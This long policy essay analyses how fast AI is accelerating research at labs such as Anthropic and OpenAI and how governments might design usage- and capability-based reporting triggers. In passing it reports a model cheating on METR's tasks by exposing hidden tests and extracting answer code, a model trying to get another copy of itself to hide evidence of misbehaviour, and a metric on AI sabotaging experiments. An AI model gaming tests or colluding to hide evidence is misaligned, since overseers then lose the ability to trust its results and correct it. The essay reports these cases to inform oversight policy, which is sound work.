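Outsiders have tried to estimate AI's contribution without such access. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay written just before the announcement of Mythos Preview, estimates that AI sped up research engineering about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kwa argues from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much a researcher there could get done. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every line still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. The eightfold rise exceeded this limit, so agents must have freed up far more of researchers' time than the half spent coding.

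But this conclusion depends on the disputed value of the new lines. A reader of Kwa's note points out that coding agents may let a team test more ideas in code without increasing the share that turn out to be good. The extra code would still save some effort, because each idea takes less work to test, but the saving would be far smaller than one would expect from the line count.

### Why staff overestimate their own gains

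Anthropic has repeatedly asked its employees how much AI helps them, and the answers have risen much faster than any measure of the company's progress:

| Date | Model | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 times (median of heavy users) |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times (median) |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times (average) |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | about 12 times (average) |

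The first row comes from comments on the Opus 4.5 system card that the forum user wunan quotes. The comments also give a mean of more than three, so comparing a median with an average is risky. The October figure comes from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. The mid-2026 figure follows from The Indian Express' report that the answers had doubled within a few months. The Decoder notes that Anthropic cited METR's research on developers who overestimate their gains when it cautioned that the March answer was probably too high.

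In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, and for each task METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Most chose a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they expected AI to save 24 minutes and afterward believed it had saved 20, but it actually added 19.

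So they took about one and a half times as long as they believed (119 minutes instead of 80). Dividing the fourfold answer from March by the same factor would reduce it to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether people make the same error with the agents of 2026, which can work for hours while their users do something else. METR's Nate Rush said the study didn't explain why the developers misjudged their speed. Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, suspects people enjoy pressing a button that might solve the whole problem, even when it rarely does.

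The trial is weak evidence of how much today's agents help. METR (2026) has collected newer data on how AI speeds up developers, to help improve its estimates for AI research. Such trials are becoming harder to run because people who depend on agents may refuse to do half of their tasks without them, and those who still agree probably gain the least from agents.

Self-reports can mislead even when people judge their time correctly, because respondents can take "productivity" to mean either speed or value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked mainly about the value of what they produced with AI, since this can differ from the time saved. In one of its examples, a researcher has AI build an interactive dashboard in half an hour instead of 16 hours, which is 32 times faster. But if the dashboard is worth only two hours of work to the researcher, its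 value is only four times the half hour spent on it.

Small surveys add further errors. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one answer changes the result by five percentage points. Even if all 20 really answered "no", as many as 14% of the whole staff might still say "yes", because a random sample of 20 would then contain no "yes" answers about 5% of the time (0.86 to the 20th power).

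According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report also relied on internal test results and monitoring for signs of acceleration, but these weren't public either. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

Even if the answer of 12 is correct, Anthropic's models wouldn't necessarily improve 12 times faster, because research also needs chips. The formula used earlier for OpenAI's survey gave compute a weight of about 0.59, so making everyone 12 times as productive would raise a team's output by a factor of 12^0.41, or about 2.8. That is close to the top of METR's range. But the same OpenAI survey implied that agents made teams only about 23% more productive. People seem to value agents much less when they have to offer chips or colleagues in exchange than when they vote with an emoji,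 and asking about trades is probably the better method.

### Whether the gain feeds on itself

Better models might speed up research, which would produce better models sooner. At twice its old pace, Anthropic makes what used to be a year's progress in six months. If the AI improvements from each such step raise the pace by another 25%, the next step takes 4.8 months, the one after that 3.8, and so on. Infinitely many such steps would take only 30 months in total, so something must slow progress down at some point.

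Research may also get harder. If each step makes the next one 25% harder, the added difficulty cancels out the growth in AI's help, and the pace stays at twice the old rate. At 40%, the pace would fall even though the models kept improving. The pace will double again only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

METR found no evidence that limits in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This makes a quick end to the speed-up less likely, but METR isn't confident in its assessment and changed its mind about these limits several times as it got more detail. It also found that AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to model training by itself, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

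### Did use rise before progress?

The dates at Anthropic look like this:

| Date | Use | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude writes a few percent of merged code | Old pace |
| August 2025 | Staff report using Claude in 59% of their work | Old pace |
| October 2025 | Claude writes about half of the code, by Redwood Research's estimate | METR's faster period begins |
| February 2026 | Claude leads under 1% of R&D | Mythos Preview is about five months ahead of trend |
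| August 2026 | Claude leads 26% of R&D | AI's contribution is close to a factor of 2 |

Heavy use of AI probably came too late to explain the start of the speed-up, although use and progress appear to have risen together in October 2025. If research takes about five months to affect a model's scores, the work behind that autumn's models was done in the spring. Claude Code had only just come out then, and METR's trial found that AI of that generation slowed experienced developers down. This timing fits METR's view that other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025.

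The later part is harder to date because the cause may have changed while the pace stayed the same. For example, progress could run at 1.9 times the old rate throughout the year. At first, hiring and new methods would contribute 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and AI 0.2. By the following October, AI would contribute 0.7 and hiring and new methods 0.2, making AI's share 78%, close to METR's estimate. A chart of benchmark scores would show a single straight line, with no sign of when AI became the larger contributor.

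Causation also runs in both directions, since staff use a model more when it is better. The Indian Express describes the unreleased models as the cause of the acceleration, but Model 4 finished training in September or October, so it can hardly have sped up anything METR measured before leaving on 29 October. Model 4 is therefore much better evidence that progress was faster than evidence of why.

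At OpenAI, agent use per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October 2026. By the rough calculation given earlier, the company's published success rates for March and October imply that its agents' 50% horizon on its own research tasks doubled about every five months. That is no faster than the doubling every four months or so usually given for METR's tests, and the 80% horizon grew much more slowly. Naam has good reason to be skeptical of claims that research ability has exploded. But the period from May to October is too short for the extra use to show up in finished models. If the estimate of 8 to 14 months is about right, the effect should become visible in 2027.

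The evidence from Anthropic can't establish which came first, but it does put a loose upper limit on the delay. If Claude was writing half of the code by October 2025, and AI was responsible for most of the speed-up by October 2026, getting from one to the other took at most a year, and perhaps only a few months. Comparing Anthropic's teams would narrow this down, because some adopted agents much earlier than others. METR saw code output for some research teams and records of which staff had contributed to progress. If the early adopters' research sped up first, the time between their adoption of agents and their faster research would directly measure the delay.

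## Why a usage trigger may come late, and when it does not

Suppose a law obliges laboratories to notify a government office once agents launch half of their training runs. An obvious objection to this kind of usage-based trigger is that the notice will always come too late:

1. A model can do a kind of work before staff routinely use it for that work.
2. The trigger doesn't fire until use is routine.
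3. The danger starts as soon as the model has the capability.
4. So the trigger fires after the danger has started.

In the imagined laboratory whose agents gradually took over its training runs, the notice would come in June, although the model could do the work in January. The conclusion follows if all three premises hold for the same capability, but each has exceptions.

Capability usually comes before routine use, but people sometimes hand over work before AI can do it reliably. In an earlier example, agents were doing 30% of a laboratory's eight-hour tasks four months before they could do such tasks with 80% reliability. The capability that staff use may also differ from the one that worries the government. Claude was probably writing half of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025. A trigger at that level would have fired about a year before METR found that the company's pace had roughly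 doubled, mostly because of AI. It would also have fired four months before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of that model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Officials might well have dismissed such an early notice as a false alarm.

A trigger set at a low level of use can fire before use becomes routine. Agents in the imagined laboratory launched 5% of training runs in February, so a trigger at 5% would have fired a month after the model became able to do the work. But at 5%, staff may just be trying the model out. A change in permissions may be a better early sign. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of the actions AI systems are allowed to take and the human approval each action requires. Agents can't routinely launch training runs until someone allows them to, so the list should normally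 change before use becomes routine.

### What a nine-month wait costs

The cost of waiting depends on how much models improve in the meantime. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then over a wait of w months it grows by a factor of

2^(w/d)

Suppose that staff take six months to adopt a capability and the laboratory takes another three months to report it. In those nine months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 4.8 times (2^(9/4)). If staff take one month and the laboratory reports within a week, it grows only about 1.2 times. If the best model could do eight-hour tasks at the start, then by the time the government received the report, the best model could do 38-hour tasks in the first case and ten-hour tasks in the second.

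These delays are illustrative and don't describe any actual laboratory. The result also depends on the doubling time, for which METR's original estimate was seven months and a recent one is 3.6:

| Growth in the horizon before anyone hears | Doubles every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months to adopt, three to report | 5.7 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| One month to adopt, one week to report | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

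At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 during the six months of adoption and by a further 1.7 during the three months of reporting. A government can't do much about how quickly staff adopt a model, but it can demand faster reports. If the laboratory reported within a week, the total growth would fall from a factor of 4.8 to about 2.9. Three months is roughly the worst case for quarterly reports. A laboratory that passed the level halfway through a quarter would report it six weeks later, when the horizon would have grown by a total factor of 3.7.

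The time left to prepare may be a more useful measure, because a model with a horizon 4.8 times as long isn't necessarily 4.8 times as dangerous. Suppose officials worry about models with a 64-hour horizon and need six months to prepare for them. If the best model reaches eight hours in January and the horizon doubles three times over the next year, it will be 64 hours by the following January. Officials who learn of the eight-hour model after five weeks have almost eleven months left to prepare, but if they learn of it after nine months, they have only three.

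Companies need time to prepare too. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold Anthropic has set for itself, when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. METR's estimate for October 2026 was around that threshold. If Anthropic started this work only when it reached the threshold, the protections would be late.

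Capabilities would grow more during the same wait if AI research itself sped up. If horizons doubled every two months, they would grow almost 23-fold in nine months. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research worried that faster progress would leave people less time to notice new capabilities, understand them and intervene. Brinsa adds that new generations of models could arrive faster while laboratories get further ahead of the people who assess their risks.

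### Dangers that need use and dangers that don't

If the danger is faster AI research, it starts when AI is used for research, because a model that could run experiments speeds up nothing if nobody uses it for them. The workshop's participants also worried that people would understand and control less of the research as AI did more of it, and this too can happen only through use. Toner and colleagues expect both problems to grow with the degree of automation, which is roughly what a usage measure is meant to track.

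A usage trigger can therefore come before the effect. By the rough estimate given earlier, heavy use takes 8 to 14 months to produce a visible change in the pace of progress. If the laboratory took three months to report its usage, the notice would still arrive 5 to 11 months before the change became visible. The first models to benefit from the faster research might arrive five months after heavy use began, only two months after the notice.

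Something similar happened at Anthropic. The company published its eightfold rise in merged code per engineer in June 2026, and Kwa based his estimate of researchers' gains on it in early July. METR published its estimate of the company's actual pace in November, so outsiders had the usage figure five months before they had a good estimate of the effect.

The usage figure was hard to interpret, though, because an eightfold rise fits very different scenarios. In one of Kwa's scenarios, agents make coding at least 23 times faster, researchers spend much of the saved time on other bottlenecks, and they end up 2.75 times as productive overall. In another, coding becomes so worthwhile that researchers nearly double the time they spend on it, and their output of code per hour rises only 4.2-fold. A government told of the eightfold rise would still have to find out which scenario was closer to the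 truth.

Theft is different, because a thief can take a model that nobody uses yet. During Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, only a small group of testers had access, so any measure of staff use would have been close to zero. Someone who stole the model that day would have had all of its abilities. The thief would also have faced an adoption delay, because they would have needed chips, tools and some practice, but the length of that delay would not have depended on Anthropic's staff.

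Misuse requires far less than routine use, since one person may do great damage with a model's help in a single successful attack. The abilities needed for misuse may also have little to do with AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but says none of them reaches that level in AI self-improvement. A trigger based on how much research AI does at OpenAI would be a poor guide to how much these models could help a hacker.

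A capability that staff have barely used can also reach the outside world all at once, when the company starts selling the model. Customers may find uses for it within days that nobody at the laboratory had tried. The objection that usage triggers come too late is therefore a good one for theft, misuse or a sudden release, and a government worried about these needs some test of what models can do. The objection is much weaker when the worry is faster research.

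### Unused capability taken up within weeks

Even for faster research, a usage trigger may give very little warning. Suppose a laboratory's agents could run 60% of its experiments but run only 10%, because the cluster doesn't accept jobs from them. Then someone builds a tool that lets the agents submit jobs, and the share climbs steadily to 60% in four weeks. A trigger at 50% would fire less than a week before the climb ends. With quarterly reports, the government might read 10% in one report and 60% in the next. If the same climb took ten months, the trigger would fire two months before the end.

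Laboratories have seen jumps of about this size. In the summer of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI rose nearly fourfold in about a month, perhaps because staff had just got a better model. A shortage of chips might slow the jump in the example, since running six times as many agents takes about six times as many chips. But a laboratory whose agents used 3% of its chips would need only another 15% of its chips, which it could free by postponing some experiments.

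The usage figure alone doesn't show whether a jump is likely. Suppose two laboratories both report that agents run 10% of their experiments, but the first one's agents could run at most 12% and the second one's could run 60%. The first laboratory's figure can't rise much until it has a better model, while the second's could rise sixfold within weeks. Only a capability evaluation could reveal this difference in advance.

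In the most extreme case, which Toner and colleagues call a major strategic surprise, AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside it. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely this was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for.

It is also hard to predict when a rising measure will reach a given level. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026. If that share kept growing by about four percentage points a month, it would reach half in February 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve common in technology adoption, it would have reached half in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, though he may mean considerably more than half of it.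 All these forecasts are based on the same few months of data.

### When the measure falls or changes

A security restriction can lower a usage measure just when concern is highest. OpenAI imposed its 2026 restrictions at a time when a government would particularly want to hear from a laboratory.

Even a short ban can keep a laboratory below a trigger. Suppose agents launch 55% of a company's training runs from 1 July to 19 September, and the company then bans them from launching any for the last 11 days of the quarter. If people launch those runs instead, the quarterly average falls to about 48%, and a 50% trigger doesn't fire.

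The lower figure is partly right about faster research, since agents that can't launch runs don't save anyone time on them. But the model that led to the ban still exists, and someone could steal it. The company may also train better models during the ban, in which case unused capability builds up and use can jump when the ban ends.

A company can also change what it counts. OpenAI did so with its agent-workdays in 2026, and Google presumably did so with its share of AI-written code in 2024. Neither company had a legal trigger to avoid. Most changes like these are probably innocent, because tools change and old measures stop making sense, so a deliberate change would be harder to spot.

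A company that wanted to stay below a trigger could do so with small adjustments. Anthropic's 26% would be just above a trigger at 25%, but if the raters decided that Claude had merely collaborated on one in twenty of the tasks it was rated as leading, the index would drop to 24.7%. Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A company could also have an engineer click "approve" before every launch, so that agents no longer launched anything on their own.

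A company has more room to influence the figure it reports through its choice of period and denominator. Anthropic estimates that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. Both figures come from a single week in July. There is no sign that Anthropic chose that week to look good, but a company subject to a trigger might choose an unrepresentative week, such as one with a holiday.

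### Capability tests can also be late or wrong

These problems may make it seem safer to base a trigger on tests of what models can do. However, tests have gone wrong too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. On one task, the model packed its intermediate submissions with code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

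| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 18 months of progress, twice the nine-month wait in the earlier example. A trigger at 50 hours would have fired under two of the three methods. Both gave results far above 16 hours, the most METR had said it could measure reliably with the tasks it had.

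In the end METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. That judgment seems reasonable, but a company could easily dispute a legal trigger that depended on it.

Tests also stop being useful as warnings once models pass nearly all of them. By February 2026 this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models work on their own, so the company's conclusion about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%,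 so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant.

METR also objected that Anthropic had set out to rule out only full automation. AI might do all of the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still decided what to work on. Progress could then speed up massively even though no model could fully replace a researcher. A test for full replacement would give no warning, whereas most usage measures would already be very high.

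Outsiders can also learn the results of capability assessments late. METR published its review of the February report in May, three months after the release of Opus 4.6. In November, METR said that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR's statement came 16 weeks after 15 July, and a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 1.9 times in that period.

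Chan and colleagues list several other reasons why capability scores can mislead. Test questions taken from public sources may enter a model's training data and inflate its score. Results also depend on the tools a model gets, which makes different tests hard to compare. Companies may leave out results that look weak. The tasks are also tidier than real research, so scores can show that automated research is getting closer, but perhaps not how far away it still is.

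People who knew the capability results well have also misjudged their consequences. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The team at METR, which runs the best-known capability tests, hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

A model can also pass a test without the result ever mattering in practice. The AI tools of early 2025 scored well on coding benchmarks for their time, yet they slowed down the experienced developers in METR's trial. A trigger based on those benchmarks might have set off a costly investigation into a speed-up that didn't exist. The same could happen if a model learned to launch training runs but its laboratory never let it, although the model would still be worth stealing.

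Use can reveal abilities that no test looked for. While monitoring its staff's use of models, OpenAI found several incidents, which it shared with METR. In some of them, a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught these attempts, but worried that later models might get better at evading the monitors. It said that a traditional test before release can't settle this question, because answering it requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

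Everyday use also produces far more evidence than a test. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. A behavior that appears once in ten million transcripts would therefore occur several times a week, although the software might not recognize it. A count of agent hours would not reveal such behavior, but the records behind the count could, and a company that measures its usage carefully will generally have those records.

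Evidence from use can also show that a model is less dangerous than people feared. METR concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low based on its own tests and months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a whole field of research. Anthropic's February report alone would probably not have convinced METR. When a laboratory keeps a model to itself, there is no public use to draw on, and the closest substitute is the laboratory's records of how its own staff use the model.

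## Trigger designs and reporting rules that allow for the delay

A government that wants earlier warning can change the event that sets off a notice, or make laboratories report faster. In the imagined laboratory, agents launched 5% of training runs in February, 30% in May and 55% in June. A trigger at half fires in June, but others would have fired sooner:

| Trigger | Fires in | Months gained |
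|---|---|---|
| A model passes a test of launching runs | January | 5 |
| Staff get access to the model | February | 4 |
| Agents launch 10% of runs | About March | 3 |
| The share rises 25 points in three months | May | 1 |
| Agents launch half of runs | June | 0 |

The earlier notices give officials less information. In January they would learn that a model can launch runs, but not whether anyone will let it do so.

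### A lower threshold

Anthropic's code share gives a rough idea of what a lower threshold gains. Take its two published figures as 2% in February 2025 and 80% in May 2026, and suppose that the share followed a logistic curve in between. On such a curve, the ratio of AI lines to human lines grows by the same factor every month. Here it goes from 1/49 to 4, a 196-fold rise in 15 months, which means it doubles about every two months. The share then passes each level at about these dates:

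| Threshold | Date | Months before 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | May 2025 | 8 |
| 10% | July 2025 | 6 |
| 25% | October 2025 | 3 |
| 50% | January 2026 | 0 |

A trigger at 10% would have fired about six months before one at 50%, which is a substantial gain at the recent pace of progress.

This is only an illustration, based on two endpoints and an assumed curve. Redwood Research estimated that the share was about half in October 2025, three months earlier than on the curve. A curve through 2% in February and 50% in October would pass 10% in June, so the lower threshold would be crossed four and a half months before the higher one. The starting point is also uncertain, because Anthropic described it only as "low single digits". With the original later endpoint, the gap would be five and a half months if that meant 1% and just over seven if it meant 4%.

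An early trigger causes false alarms. If officials had investigated Anthropic in July 2025, they would probably have found little to worry about, since METR's trial that year found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Google would have passed 10% between 2022 and 2024, mostly because of autocomplete. If early notices keep turning out to be harmless, officials may stop reading them carefully. They could limit the harm from false alarms by asking for little at 10%, such as a short form and more frequent figures, and saving a full investigation for a higher level.

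A low threshold on a fast-growing measure is hard to delay much through small misreporting. If Anthropic had credited a tenth of Claude's code to people, it would have delayed a 10% trigger by only about ten days on this curve. To delay it by more than two months, Anthropic would have had to misattribute half of Claude's code, which is much harder to pass off as an honest mistake.

### Growth rates and access dates

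A trigger on growth is less useful for the code share. Quarterly readings from the same curve would be 2%, 6%, 14%, 33%, 58% and 80%. A trigger that fires when the share rises by at least 15 percentage points in a quarter would fire in November 2025, four months after the share passed 10% and two months before it reached 50%.

Triggers based on growth are more useful for measures without an upper limit. Nobody knows how many agent-workdays per researcher would be dangerous, but OpenAI's figure rose elevenfold between May and October 2026. A rule could require an explanation whenever such a measure doubles within three months. A growth trigger can also catch a sudden jump if someone checks the figures often enough.

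Such a rule would produce false alarms when use recovers from a security ban. In the earlier example, agents' share of launches rose from 5% to 40% in a month, but it had been 55% before the ban. Comparing each month's share with the previous high, rather than with the previous month, would avoid this. A growth rule can also miss slow growth. A laboratory whose share rises by 14 points every quarter would go from 5% to 89% in a year and a half without setting off a 15-point trigger, so the rule needs a trigger at a fixed level as well.

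A reporting rule triggered by internal access applies once staff can use a model, even if they haven't adopted it yet. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models. If staff got access to each one soon after it was trained, such a rule would have produced three notices by about November 2026. Outsiders instead learned about all three from METR's report.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a new model and what counts as access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a company can train an internal model further on its own code, connect it to new tools and split it into several variants, all without a release. Requiring a notice for each version might produce dozens a month, while requiring one only for "major" models lets the company decide which ones are major. The company could also describe months of heavy use as testing.

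A workable rule might require a company to notify officials once more than 100 employees can use a model, or once the model has permission to start jobs on the main cluster. The notice would probably have to be confidential, because it would reveal that an unreleased model exists, which is valuable information to competitors. Officials would also not learn from it how much employees use the model.

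### Faster reports

Monthly reports would cut the average wait to learn that a threshold has been crossed to about two weeks, from six weeks under quarterly reports. This would save about a month, less than the six months saved by lowering the threshold, but it doesn't require guessing which level matters.

Shares measured over short periods are noisier. Suppose a laboratory launches 200 runs a week, and agents launch 48% of them in the long term. Chance alone would put the agents' share at 50% or more in about 30% of weeks. Measured over a quarter's 2,600 runs, the share would reach 50% only about 2% of the time. Requiring three weeks in a row at or above a 50% threshold lowers the chance of a false notice in any given three weeks to about 3%, and delays a genuine notice by only two weeks.

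California gives laboratories 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, according to Kwon and Casper. A usage rule could set a similar deadline that starts when the measure passes the threshold, so that the report doesn't wait for the end of a quarter. Weekly counts would take little effort for a laboratory that already logs its agents' work. An index like Anthropic's would take more effort because someone has to rate thousands of tasks.

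### A capability test with a usage measure

Because usage alone doesn't reveal unused capability, the most informative design combines a test with a usage measure:

| | Little use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails the test | Quarterly reports | Check whether the test is out of date or staff are accepting poor work |
| Model passes the test | Protect the model against theft and report usage weekly | Full review |

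The option in the bottom left cell recovers most of the lost time because the laboratory would start reporting weekly as soon as its model passed. A sudden rise in use would then show up within days.

The rule also has to specify whether one signal is enough. Suppose that in a quarter when nothing is wrong, the test gives a false alarm 20% of the time and the usage measure 10%. When something is wrong, the test misses it 20% of the time and the usage measure 30%. If the errors are independent, the two rules compare as follows:

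| | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either fires | 28% | 6% |
| Act only if both fire | 2% | 44% |

It therefore makes sense to let either signal trigger a minor measure, such as weekly reports, and to require both for a disruptive one, such as a halt to training. But a model can be stolen before staff start to use it, so it should get better protection once it passes the test.

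The errors won't be independent if a company is trying to avoid the trigger. It could give the model poor tools during the test and have engineers approve every launch, which would lower both signals. This design also requires the most disclosure, because officials would see both what unreleased models can do and how the company uses them. Kwon and Casper add that someone would have to keep updating the tests as models improve.

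### Proposals from GovAI and CSET

The most detailed proposal for what to measure is from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Chan and colleagues drew up 14 metrics. They want companies to begin tracking the metrics, outside groups to estimate headcount and computing power from public sources, and governments to develop systems for confidential reporting. They consider four metrics especially promising for governments:

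| Metric | Sensitivity | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run | High | Researchers may understate it |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment | Moderate to high | Models may hide some attempts |
| How computing power is divided among training, experiments, internal agents and customers | High | Companies may sort it differently |
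| Computing's share of research spending | Moderate | Larger training runs raise it too |

The last of these is the easiest to calculate from existing accounts. If a laboratory spends $900 million on computing for research and $300 million on everything else, computing's share is 75%. If chip prices double and nothing else changes, it rises to 86%. The division of computing power is more informative, because a rise in internal agents' use relative to customers' use is harder to explain by general growth.

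Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might receive some of these figures as industry-wide totals or averages, to protect commercial secrets. Such figures would be adequate for following a trend but wouldn't work for a trigger. If AI leads 60% of the research at one laboratory and 10% at each of two others, the average is 27%, and officials can't tell from it that one laboratory is far ahead.

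The paper describes many of the metrics as lagging indicators and warns that there may be much less time to intervene once they look worrying. The relationship between automation and progress may also be very uneven. If the only task left to people, such as setting the direction of research, is holding everything else up, automating it could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the metrics. Even permission lists can mislead, because staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them.

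The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ranked indicators by how feasible and how valuable they are. In their report on its workshop, Toner and colleagues describe benchmarks as leading indicators and companies' own use of AI as a trailing one. They still mark several internal indicators as especially valuable, including the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, the pace of research progress and researchers' impressions. They consider data on the gap between internal and public models easy to collect, and this gap is the indicator most relevant to an access trigger.

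CSET's workshop didn't settle on firm policy recommendations. One option in its report is disclosure in two tiers, with sensitive details going to the government and a more general account to the public. Companies could disclose voluntarily, through their existing technical partnerships with the government, or the government could require disclosure using legal powers such as the Defense Production Act.

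Participants with government experience said that companies already tell agencies a good deal informally, and that a strict legal duty to report might lead company lawyers to restrict what staff share. A law could also specify a measure that soon stops being useful. This is a realistic risk, since Google's share of code written by AI went from 25% to 75% in 18 months. A statute could avoid this problem by creating the duty to report and letting an agency choose the measures and revise them each year.

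### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

In its September account, OpenAI says companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with little or no human help. It promises to keep publishing its own figures even without such a law. But it doesn't propose a threshold or say what should happen when a figure passes one. It also notes that the easiest measures to collect are hard to interpret and that better ones are hard to develop.

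A duty to publish would also need fixed definitions, because OpenAI has already changed how it counts agent-workdays. A simple remedy would be to require companies that change a measure to publish results under both the old and new definitions for at least two quarters.

Anthropic has relied more on giving outsiders access. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company began arranging METR's investigation earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. He argues that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

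Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on what was missing. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A law could give official evaluators the same right, so that a company can protect its methods without hiding that it has removed something.

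An invited review still depends on the company's consent. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants lawmakers to see METR's full report. Requiring regular reports would be more useful for a trigger than this single disclosure, because they would show how the figures change.

### What the law requires on internal use

Kwon and Casper examined three sets of rules and one American bill as they stood in January 2026:

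| | Application to internal use | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Explicit | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; reports of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Explicit, for models with a link to the state | The same, plus a registration every two years |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Likely, but untested | A high-level safety framework; reports of serious incidents |
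| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | A duty to cooperate, but no penalty unless the company releases the model | Code, data and model weights on request |

The two state laws have nearly identical rules on internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review these assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter they must send officials a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use.

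None of this requires a laboratory to report how much it uses AI. A company could submit quarterly summaries without mentioning agent hours or the share of its code that AI writes and of its research that AI leads. Toner and colleagues likewise found that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice do little to make the automation of AI research visible.

The word "extensively" is the closest thing to a usage threshold in the state laws, and neither law defines it. It could refer to the number of users, the hours that agents run, or how much staff depend on the results. According to Kwon and Casper, none of the four frameworks sets a numerical level of internal use that triggers a duty. Defining "extensively" would be the simplest way to add one. For instance, the term could apply to a model once agents running on it launch 10% of a laboratory's training runs.

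The EU's rules are harder to interpret. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exception shouldn't cover commercial model development. They also cite a passage under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system in use. Yet they say officials would mostly see only the high-level framework for internal models, because the Code requires detailed reports only for models on the market. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, developers should have to submit detailed reports for internal models too. A regulator or a court will probably have to decide whether it does. Toner and colleagues note that the Act may not cover use outside the EU at all.

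Kwon and Casper identify three gaps, the first of which is uncertainty about scope. Another is timing, because the rules are written for a product that changes at distinct moments. In their example, a company assesses a model in January and then adjusts its training and tools daily through February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code lists new tools and increased computing power as reasons to update an assessment, but it leaves companies to judge whether a change is big enough to require an update.

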